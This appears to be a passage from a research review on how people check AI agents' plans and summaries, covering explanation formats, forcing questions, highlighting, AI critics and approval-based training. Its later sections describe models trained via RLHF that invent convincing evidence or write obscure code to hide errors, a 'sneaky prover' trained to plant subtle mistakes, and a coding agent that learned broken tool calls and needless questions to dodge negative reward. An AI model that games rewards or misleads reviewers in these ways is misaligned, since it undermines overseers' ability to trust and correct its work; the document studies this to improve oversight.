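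*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer isn't enough, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and checked whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

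| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | People with AI did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people working with the AI also did better than either people or the AI alone when they saw only its answer and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the decision isn't always obvious. For example, they count written arguments about long documents as unverifiable in an experiment that found no benefit, but interactive arguments about long texts as verifiable in one that found a benefit. The test would be stronger if someone sorted the experiments without knowing their results.

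Their argument also helps explain why some of the agent's answers are hard to check. Suppose an AI has to say which of three exits has the shortest route, and it draws a route to one of them. The reader can confirm that this route works, but to confirm that it is the shortest, they need to see the best routes to all three exits. Fok and Weld conjecture this but didn't test it.

One of the wrong answers in the controlled test was of this kind. The task was to find which investment fund in a group had grown least over five years. An accurate screenshot of the chosen fund's figures may not show the reader that another fund grew less.

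### Explanation formats in radiology

Radiologists have the expertise that most participants in these experiments lacked, so they might get more out of an explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

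| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for cases where the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was correct, and the second is for cases where both were wrong. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

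Radiologists who read the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who got little or no explanation, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors than a bare answer would. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, which may be true when it is compared with the ranked list.

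Something else must explain the gain over showing the answer alone. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists were somewhat more willing to accept its correct diagnoses. This resembles the controlled test of Magentic-UI, where people rejected fewer correct answers but didn't catch more errors.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. One analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured step-by-step reasoning. A second, limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, found no significant effect, but it left out the cases where the format might matter most. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so a different set of cases could easily change the 30.4% figure.

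The ranked list looks like the riskiest format, even though it resembles the way doctors normally consider a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. A list of an agent's assumptions could have the same effect. If none of the four assumptions listed is about the youth price, a reader may conclude that the agent made no assumption about it.

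### Showing the evidence itself

A screen can also show readers the agent's sources in a form they can check quickly. Zhang and colleagues' tool, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent relied on, reopens them as live pages with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent was looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, the reader can see whether it searched in the right city and sorted the results by price. The sorted page also shows the alternatives, which a link to the chosen apartment would not.

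Zhang and colleagues report that, in a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort that checking took on tasks people completed correctly. This result doesn't show that people caught more errors.

A better display may help people locate errors in an agent's record. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of a coding agent's work with the agent's ordinary logs. People answered questions about ten records faster and more accurately with the visual display. But some questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, so people knew there was an error to find. Someone reviewing an agent's work in practice has to suspect the error first.

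For the aquarium tickets, a live page could show at a glance that the box for Washington residents was not ticked. A guessed youth price would have no source page, and the reader might notice that. But a missing page wouldn't prove that the agent made up the price. HANSEL found only 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so it may have missed the page where the agent found the price.

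## Which changes to a review screen raise the catch rate?

Reviewers catch more errors when the screen marks where they are likely to be. In an experiment at Accenture, a consulting firm, marking what an AI-written text had left out raised the share of omissions people found from 17% to about half. The benefit of making people stop and think before they accept an AI's suggestion is less clear, because they follow fewer wrong suggestions but probably fewer right ones too. There is little direct evidence on whether linking each claim to its source helps. AI critics, which look for errors in another model's output, can find a large share of them, but they also raise false alarms, and reviewers may stop looking wherever the critic has found nothing.

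### Stopping people before they accept

Atlassian's "Early Draft" label only told reviewers that a text was unfinished, but a forcing question requires them to answer before they can continue. Such a question is a kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgment to make the person reason. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interruptions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to press a button, make their own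 choice or wait 30 seconds.

The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Interrupted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The interruptions clearly helped when the AI was wrong, though they undid less than half of the harm, since people with no AI did much better on the same questions. Over all questions they made no difference. If people did better on the wrong suggestions and no better overall, they probably did worse on the right ones. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that figure, but it follows from the others:

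overall accuracy = 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong + 0.75 × accuracy when it is right.

Solving for the last term gives about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 67% for those who were interrupted, which means false alarm rates of about 28% and 33%. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, and the gap may be due to chance.

Some of the effect may also have nothing to do with thinking, because people who never pressed the button never saw the suggestion and so couldn't follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

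The added time is clear only for the 30-second wait. For the other changes, Buçinca and colleagues measured how people felt about the system. People found the interrupted versions more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and people who did better on the wrong suggestions tended to like and trust the system less. A company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction might well choose one that helps people catch fewer errors.

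The researchers also warn that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy hard thinking, and on the full task only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11% correct). But both groups got much better at spotting the ingredient that the AI had missed, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others.

Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits from the analysis for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. A company can't exclude its careless users, who may be the most likely to click through any interruption.

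### Asking about the plan

None of these interruptions includes a question about what the AI produced. Ghosh and colleagues describe the meal experiment as making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but it only delayed or hid the suggestion. In their own experiment with the council plan, they did ask about content.

All 214 participants reviewed the same five pieces of AI writing. The AI's plans for a library notice and an essay on importing prescription drugs were sound. Each of the other three plans had one seeded error: a wrong step in the report on app reviews, a missing step in the council summary, and irrelevant steps in the news brief. In each task, people read the request and the source document, then pressed a button to see the AI's plan, followed by its draft. They rated how ready the work was, answered any forcing questions, rated it again and wrote feedback.

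Forty-five people answered a question about assumptions. They picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in proposing it, by choosing from two suggestions or writing their own answer. Fifty others answered a "what if" question, choosing the most critical step and describing what would happen if it failed or changed. Another 59 answered both questions, and 60 just pressed "Proceed".

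The assumptions question sometimes nearly gave the answer away. In the app report, the faulty step was to emphasise the positives, and one suggested assumption was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive. Anyone who opened that question saw a strong hint about the error. The error in the council plan was a missing step. Each question was attached to a step in the plan, so the missing step had no question and reviewers got no such hint. If assumptions questions work this way, they should help people catch wrong steps more than missing ones. This is only a prediction, because Ghosh and colleagues don't break the results down by both question and task.

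People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), with a Cramér's V of 0.19 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). For two groups of nearly equal size, that means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The test treats three judgments by the same person as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

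Neither group differed significantly from the people who only pressed "Proceed", and false alarms didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but their main comparison shows only that it did better than the "what if" question, which may have made people worse at catching errors.

### A model that contradicts the headline

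Ghosh and colleagues also ran a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for differences between participants. Its ranking of the groups is the reverse of the ranking in the main result, so it does not confirm that result.

| Question | Rank on raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy in the model | Accuracy if the model has right and wrong swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
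| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

In the model, people who were asked the assumptions question had 0.45 times the odds of making an accurate judgment compared with people who were asked no question (p = 0.002). Taken at face value, this means the question made people less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues report this as a key finding in their appendix, yet they describe the adjusted results as consistent with the raw ones.

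The simplest explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so the model predicts mistakes instead of correct judgments. The task results support this explanation. In the raw results, people were less accurate on tasks with seeded errors, but the model shows them as more accurate. A sentence in the appendix also describes the assumptions result as a lower chance of getting it wrong. If so, the last column of the table applies and the odds ratio becomes 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2 in favour of the assumptions question. That would be stronger support for the question than the headline result.

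Ghosh and colleagues don't say that this happened, and they define the outcome as 1 for a correct judgment. In another inconsistency, the appendix gives p = 0.002 for the comparison between asking about assumptions and asking nothing, but p = 0.33 after a correction for multiple comparisons. Even the crudest correction, multiplying by the six possible pairs of groups, would raise 0.002 only to 0.012. We can't tell from this experiment whether asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing until somebody reruns the model on the original data.

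The study already pushed everyone to look for faults, including the people with no forcing question. They all had to write feedback and were told that their performance would be judged on its correctness and quality, with a bonus for good work. Someone who simply presses "Approve" in an ordinary product gets no such push, so a forcing question might help them more than it helped these participants.

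The experiment is also weak evidence about approving a plan before an agent acts, when there is no draft to read. Participants could see the draft, which repeated the plan's error and so gave them a second chance to notice it. In separate interviews with 12 people, five concentrated on the draft first and only four started with the plan.

Those interviews do suggest how the questions might help. After seeing either kind of question, people often went back to source documents they had barely looked at. One participant had skimmed the draft about the app reviews and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions question led them to reread one step of the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the file. This fits the evidence that reviewers do better when they have something to compare the text with.

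Ghosh and colleagues measured how much effort the questions took but not how long each one took. Overall workload was about the same in every group, though people found answering the assumptions question alone less demanding than answering both. They rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone, but the pair did not significantly reduce overreliance.

A list of errors to look for is a more direct prompt than a question about assumptions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts checked a language model's answers to scholarly questions. On their own, they rarely noticed invented citation details, and one expert did so only because the answer had got their own name wrong. When given a list of specific error types, five experts found such details. The group was very small, and the experts got the list in the second phase, so practice may explain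 some of the improvement. But adding such a list to a review screen takes very little effort.

### Highlighting the likely errors

Unlike a list, highlighting shows the reviewer where to look. The Accenture experiment was an early test of highlighting and involved 140 of the firm's research professionals, according to Fortune (2024). Participants wrote two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little of ChatGPT's text as they liked, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. They had 70 hours and could consult any source.

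One group saw the text with orange highlights on statements that might be untrue. Information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out appeared in blue below the text. A second group also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and reliable sources. A third group saw no highlights.

| Measure | No highlights | Errors and omissions marked | Matching text marked as well |
|---|---|---|---|
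| Share of omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first and second summary | – | Not statistically significant | 43%, 61% |

People without highlights also missed more errors, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. If those figures are relative, a group that missed 50 errors in each summary with highlights would have missed about 65 in the first and 55 in the second without them.

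The improvement for omissions is the most impressive result. It happened because the blue text shows the missing item, so reviewers no longer have to remember it. They still missed about half of the omissions.

This only works when the software has information about what the output should contain. The blue text came from comparing the output with the prompt. A similar comparison could catch the missing action items in the council plan, because the mayor mentioned them in the request. It could not catch the missing step in the credit-card plan, because the user never said that the agent's tools needed the full card number.

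People probably found the omissions because the screen pointed them out, not because the highlights slowed them down. The researchers built the highlights on the idea of "friction", a small obstacle that slows people down and makes them think more carefully. But the group with purple highlights slowed down by far the most and found no more omissions than the group without purple highlights.

The two explanations also predict different results for errors that the tool misses. If highlights make people more careful in general, people should catch more of these unmarked errors too. If highlights only show where to look, people will catch no more of them, and perhaps fewer, because unmarked text starts to look safe. The researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, which could have settled this, but MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate result for those errors. The finished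 summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, and people who keep that much of a draft will probably keep many of its unmarked errors.

The article gives no figure for false alarms, such as correct statements that people removed because they were highlighted in orange. That rate would depend on the quality of the tool, and Accenture's experiment only simulated one. Algorithms and people together produced the highlights, so they may have been more accurate than those of a working product. The finding on time is also uncertain, because with 140 people in three groups, even a fairly large slowdown might not have been statistically significant.

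People in all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Gosline, a researcher on the project, who takes this as a sign of overconfidence. It could equally mean that the highlights helped people catch errors but taught them nothing. In that case, their catch rate would fall again as soon as the highlights disappeared.

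### Linking each claim to its source

A highlight marks a claim that may be wrong, and a link lets reviewers check it. Links should make checking easier because reviewers can go straight to one passage instead of searching a whole document. In the maze experiment, explanations were useful because they reduced the effort of checking in a similar way.

Experiments that isolate the effect of links are harder to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a summary with citations, but nobody judged the same answers without the citations. Their later screen, which linked each item to its evidence, didn't help people catch more wrong answers, but its green check marks may have cancelled out any benefit of the links.

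*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) distinguishes between search results that a language model supplies with its answer and results that people find by searching themselves. Supplied results are quicker to use, but the model's software has selected them, so a reader who looks at nothing else may never see evidence against the answer.

Links to the transcript could expose two errors in Ghosh and colleagues' council summary. The draft reports that nobody raised concerns during public comment, "indicating general community support or acceptance". A link from that sentence would take the clerk to a few lines where the chair calls out names, apparently gets no response and closes public comment. The clerk would see at once that silence is poor evidence of support. A link from "unanimously" would also expose that claim as unsupported.

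The clerk could not find the missing action items through a link, because the summary has no sentence about them to click on. They could read the whole transcript, which is only 592 words long. But reading a patient's full medical record or a log of several hundred actions would defeat the purpose of having a summary.

Links may even make a one-sided summary more convincing. The report on app reviews plays down the many complaints about syncing and reminders, but quotes users who call the app "simple, elegant, and efficient" and say that dark mode "saves my eyes during late nights". A member of the design team who clicked on these quotations would find the exact words in the file and might conclude that the report was accurate.

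A screen could also use the links in reverse, showing the source with every passage that the summary uses greyed out. The unused complaints about syncing would then stand out. Accenture's blue text did something similar with the prompt. Most of a long source would be left out for good reason, so the reader would have to decide which omissions mattered. That seems easier than remembering what ought to be in the summary, but it needs testing.

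### Adding an AI critic

Highlights and reverse links both need someone or something to find the suspect passages, which an AI critic could do automatically. OpenAI researchers tested this idea on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Their models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them.

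OpenAI followed this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, which is a good reason to keep a person in the process.

In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as judges of plans. The models read step-by-step records of household tasks, such as making coffee, and flagged actions that were unnecessary, contradictory or missing. People had produced the records by controlling a simulated robot, and other people had marked the errors in 1,408 actions.

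Recall is the judge's catch rate, the share of errors that it flagged. Precision is the share of its flags that were right.

| Judge | Flags that were right (precision) | Errors flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 68% |
| GPT o4-mini | 93% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90% | 74% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 85% | 74% |
| Simple rules | 71% | 22% |

In a second test, another model revised the plan after each round of criticism and the judge read it again. Recall rose to as much as 90%. No judge achieved both figures that Hariharan and colleagues report in their abstract, "up to 90% recall and 100% precision". The judge with 90% recall had 80% precision, and the judge with 100% precision never exceeded 68% recall. Gemini 2.5 came closest, with 89% recall and 99% precision.

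The revisions stopped when the judge had no more objections, which took three rounds or fewer for 96.5% of the sequences. Those plans may still contain errors, because further rounds don't remove an error that the judge can't detect.

These results are far better than the catch rates of people reading everyday plans, but the tasks were easier to check. Each record had a stated goal, and many errors were obvious, such as picking up a remote control while cooking. The judges were worse at noticing problems that involved steps far apart, such as picking up an object long before it was needed. They also flagged some necessary preparations as redundant. Office plans have more connections between steps that are far apart, and fewer obvious errors.

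Precision can also fall sharply when errors are rare. If 200 of 1,000 steps are faulty, a judge with 80% recall and 93% precision catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 12 sound steps, a false alarm rate of 1.5%. If only ten of the 1,000 steps are faulty, the same judge catches eight and wrongly flags about 15, so only 35% of its flags are right. A judge's precision will therefore fall as agents make fewer errors, even if its recall and false alarm rate stay the same.

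*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how many false alarms a checker can raise, using an audit of 606 flags on answers about European heart-treatment guidelines.

| What the flag turned out to be | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or false content | 284 | 47% |
| The verifier's own mistake | 235 | 39% |
| A difference between sources | 50 | 8% |
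| A mismatch between guideline versions | 37 | 6% |

Flags like these can still save a reviewer time. The developer in the earlier example skips the log because reading it takes five minutes and saves only about one minute on average. If a flag with 47% precision marks a claim, checking that claim saves an average of 0.47 × 0.9 × 60 minutes, or about 25 minutes, so it is worthwhile even though more than half of the flags are wrong. But after a run of false alarms, the developer may stop believing the flags, much as people learn to ignore permission prompts.

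Most of the genuine errors were close to correct. Of the 59 distinct cases that experts confirmed, 42% were wrong numerical thresholds and 24% changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. A wrong threshold looks like a right one, so few readers would stop to check it without a flag. Once they do, they can quickly settle the question by looking at the guideline.

### Errors that the critic and the reviewer both miss

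How much a critic adds depends on what the reviewer does with everything it doesn't flag. Let *r* be the critic's recall and *u* the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer finds. If the reviewer acts on every correct flag,

total catch rate = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches half of all errors. The table shows the total share of errors caught with a strong and a weak critic, first if the reviewer still finds half of the errors the critic doesn't flag, and then if they find only a fifth.

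| Critic's recall | Reviewer finds half of the rest | Reviewer finds a fifth of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 44% |

A strong critic is worth having even if the reviewer's own checking gets worse, but a weak one can lower the catch rate below the 50% the reviewer would have managed alone.

Reviewers may relax when they have a critic, which would lower *u*. When the breast-screening readers worked with the AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did without it. A person reading a plan may likewise assume that the parts the critic didn't flag are fine.

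The other reason, which applies even to reviewers who stay alert, is that the critic catches the errors they are good at finding. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy to spot and half hard. The critic catches all 50 easy ones and 30 of the hard ones. The reviewer, working alone, would catch 40 easy ones and ten hard ones. After the critic has finished, only 20 hard errors remain, and the reviewer finds a fifth of those, or four. Together they catch 84. Someone who multiplied the two miss rates (20% × 50% = 10% missed) would expect 90.

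Several critics that agree can have the same problem. Their agreement is less reassuring when they can all make the same mistake. In the cardiology audit, a flag that appeared in all four arms was more likely to be genuine than a flag that appeared in only one (56% against 26%). But of the 55 cases flagged in all four arms, 18 were the verifier's own mistake.

A critic and a reviewer are most likely to miss the same errors when they lack the same information. If both read only the agent's account of the aquarium visit, neither can tell whether the agent looked up the youth price or guessed it. Using a different model as the critic might help a little, but it still wouldn't have the price. Giving the critic the aquarium's price page would help much more. Extra information doesn't guarantee that a critic will catch the errors. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used had the agent's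 log and still missed most of the unsupported claims. But a critic that compares the council plan with the mayor's request can at least notice that the plan has no step for collecting the action items.

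## What happens when models are trained on reviewers' approval?

Developers train models on people's approval, so reviewers' decisions can change the model. If reviewers approve a faulty text, the training rewards the model for writing it.

In a 2024 experiment, people accepted more wrong answers from models after the models were trained on reviewers' approval, but the setup had serious flaws. Another experiment that year kept a model's solutions easy to check while the model improved, but the method needed problems with known answers. Neither experiment involved plans or summaries.

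### How approval becomes a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model so that the reward model gives its outputs higher scores.

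When people compare outputs in pairs, developers typically fit the scores *r* so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Suppose people prefer a polished plan with a missing step to a clumsy but complete one 73% of the time. The faulty plan then scores one point higher, and nothing in the data identifies the missing step as a fault.

Some developers train directly on people's approval, without a reward model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a demonstration in which a coding tool records whether a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion within ten seconds, and uses that as the reward. This leaves the programmer little time to look for bugs, and an accepted suggestion gets the same reward whether or not it has any.

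The catch rate determines how much this kind of training rewards being right. Suppose approval earns 1 and rejection earns 0. With catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, a faulty output earns 1 − *c* on average and a sound one earns 1 − *f*. The extra reward for a sound output is therefore

(1 − *f*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *f*.

In Chen and colleagues' robot puzzle, this difference was 0.52 for plain GPT-4o, so a correct plan would have earned about half a point more than a wrong one. For the everyday plans in He and colleagues' experiment, the difference was about zero. Training a model on those judgments would reward whatever made people trust a plan, whether or not the plan was correct.

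Training can also raise the reward by making faulty outputs harder to catch, which is the only way to raise it if the model can't do the task.

### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases.

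The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was trained to predict earlier ratings of similar arguments, and the other to predict preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

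| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The catch rate fell from 53% to 30% for the Chatbot Arena version and from 70% to 52% for programs. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not accepting the output, so some of this drop may come from people who went from unsure to convinced.

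A rise in approval would be good news if it came from more correct answers. For the Chatbot Arena version, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the change in correctness at −1.8 points, which is enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Let *w* be the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted. Approval counts these answers and so does the error rate. Between them, the two rates also count every right answer once, as either accepted or wrongly rejected. Therefore

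approval + error rate = correctness + 2*w*,

change in *w* = (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 9.3 points.

Almost the whole 9.4-point rise in approval consisted of wrong answers.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Reviewers used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained question-answering models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One person agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

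The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. People who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests. One trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find. Training on approval can therefore reward both fluent prose and unreadable code when they hide errors.

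### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The question-answering training cut off each passage so early that, in about 86% to 88% of examples, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

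Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version. With roughly the original setup, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, but it stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on the passage.

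Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately because real raters face the same limits. This is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, since a developer who approves a self-report without opening the log is in much the same position. But it is a poor reason to hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues say Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither limit, although a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage.

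The programming task had milder problems. The training truncated roughly a third of the prompts and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, test the other question-answering version or repeat the human study.

The human results still show how people cope with a model whose training rewarded convincing arguments and gave it little chance to be right. People missed 70% of its wrong answers, even with the passage available. But the results don't show that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions.

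Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers directly. Correctness rose, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. This supports their view that those rewards caused the problem.

### Training against a deceptive opponent

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its work harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model with this reward on grade-school maths. The model became very accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People found it harder to tell whether the solutions were correct.

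The researchers wanted to keep solutions "legible", a stricter standard than being easy to read. It requires that people accept correct solutions and aren't fooled by wrong ones that look similar.

Their method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. They then train the prover in two roles. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the "helpful" prover's solutions should be correct and the "sneaky" prover's should be wrong. Both kinds of solution go into the training data for the next verifier.

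For a solution with an above-average verifier score, the prover's reward is as follows. Any other solution earns −1.

| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | + score | − score |
| Sneaky | − score | + score |

The sneaky prover's early mistakes were often obvious. In one solution, it added 45 and 90 to get 110 and multiplied 3 by 60 to get 150. A later solution worked out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint covers 400. It divided correctly laid-out figures but got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it bought four gallons instead of three. Everything after that followed logically. (Not all the late errors were so subtle, and another solution from the same round gave November 11 days.)

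To test the effect on people, the researchers had 75 contractors judge a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from the helpful prover, with 45 seconds for each. The contractors became faster and more accurate over the training rounds. By the end, they judged the prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only on correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

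People therefore got better at detecting errors from one round of training to the next, and they did better than with a model trained on correctness alone, but no better than with the starting model. The results are for people's overall accuracy, so the improvement could include fewer false alarms as well as more errors caught.

In a pilot with ten people, accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. The participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. But it suggests that the same training can make a model better at hiding errors when it is instructed to make them.

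### What the training needed

The method depends on known answers because a convincing solution earned the helpful prover a positive reward only if it was correct. Ordinary approval training rewards a convincing solution whether or not it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the verifier's score alone, and found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions. This result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because the test was part of the same flawed pilot.

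The verifier also needed a steady supply of convincing wrong solutions to learn from. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers say poor settings might explain both failures.

Office plans have no answer key to check them against. Testers could create part of one by planting errors in the plans, but a model trained on those errors might learn to avoid only the kinds that testers think to plant.

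*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. Because the solver doesn't change, its accuracy can't fall. This resembles having a separate model summarise an agent's work. The paper reports better legibility without a loss of accuracy, but it leaves a human study to future work, so it doesn't show whether people catch more errors.

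### Newer evidence from user feedback

Since 2025, researchers have reported many side effects of training on approval, but they have mostly not measured whether people catch errors. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Such wording could hide errors, but the experiment didn't measure how many errors readers missed.

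Other side effects are easy to see. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions. In the most aggressive version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some responses repeated the word.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots already in use, reports that users often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer. A model that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. The developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and now use them only to help rank candidate responses. The bias against questions matters more for agents, because an agent trained on the same signal might draw up a confident plan when it should have asked what the user meant.

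Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent on users' reactions. It argues that real users make it harder for a model to get away with exploiting the reward, because they are trying to get work done and each attempt serves as a bug report. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, Cursor noticed that the agent had learned to make broken tool calls that avoided a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

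This argument works for faults that users notice, but a bug that nobody spots produces no complaint, and the training may even reward it. According to the summary, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits after training, but people keep incorrect edits too when they miss the errors. Published examples of exploited rewards are also limited to those that developers could see. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's outputs can be misled in the same way as its raters.

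There is very little evidence on plans and summaries, and no published experiment seems to have trained a model on people's approval of either and then measured whether they caught fewer errors. If this training does make errors in them harder to catch, the effect is likely to show up in omissions. A model's report on its own work that leaves out a failed test contains no false sentence for the reader to object to, so it would probably get more approval than a report that included the failure.

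## How is a seeded-error test built and scored?

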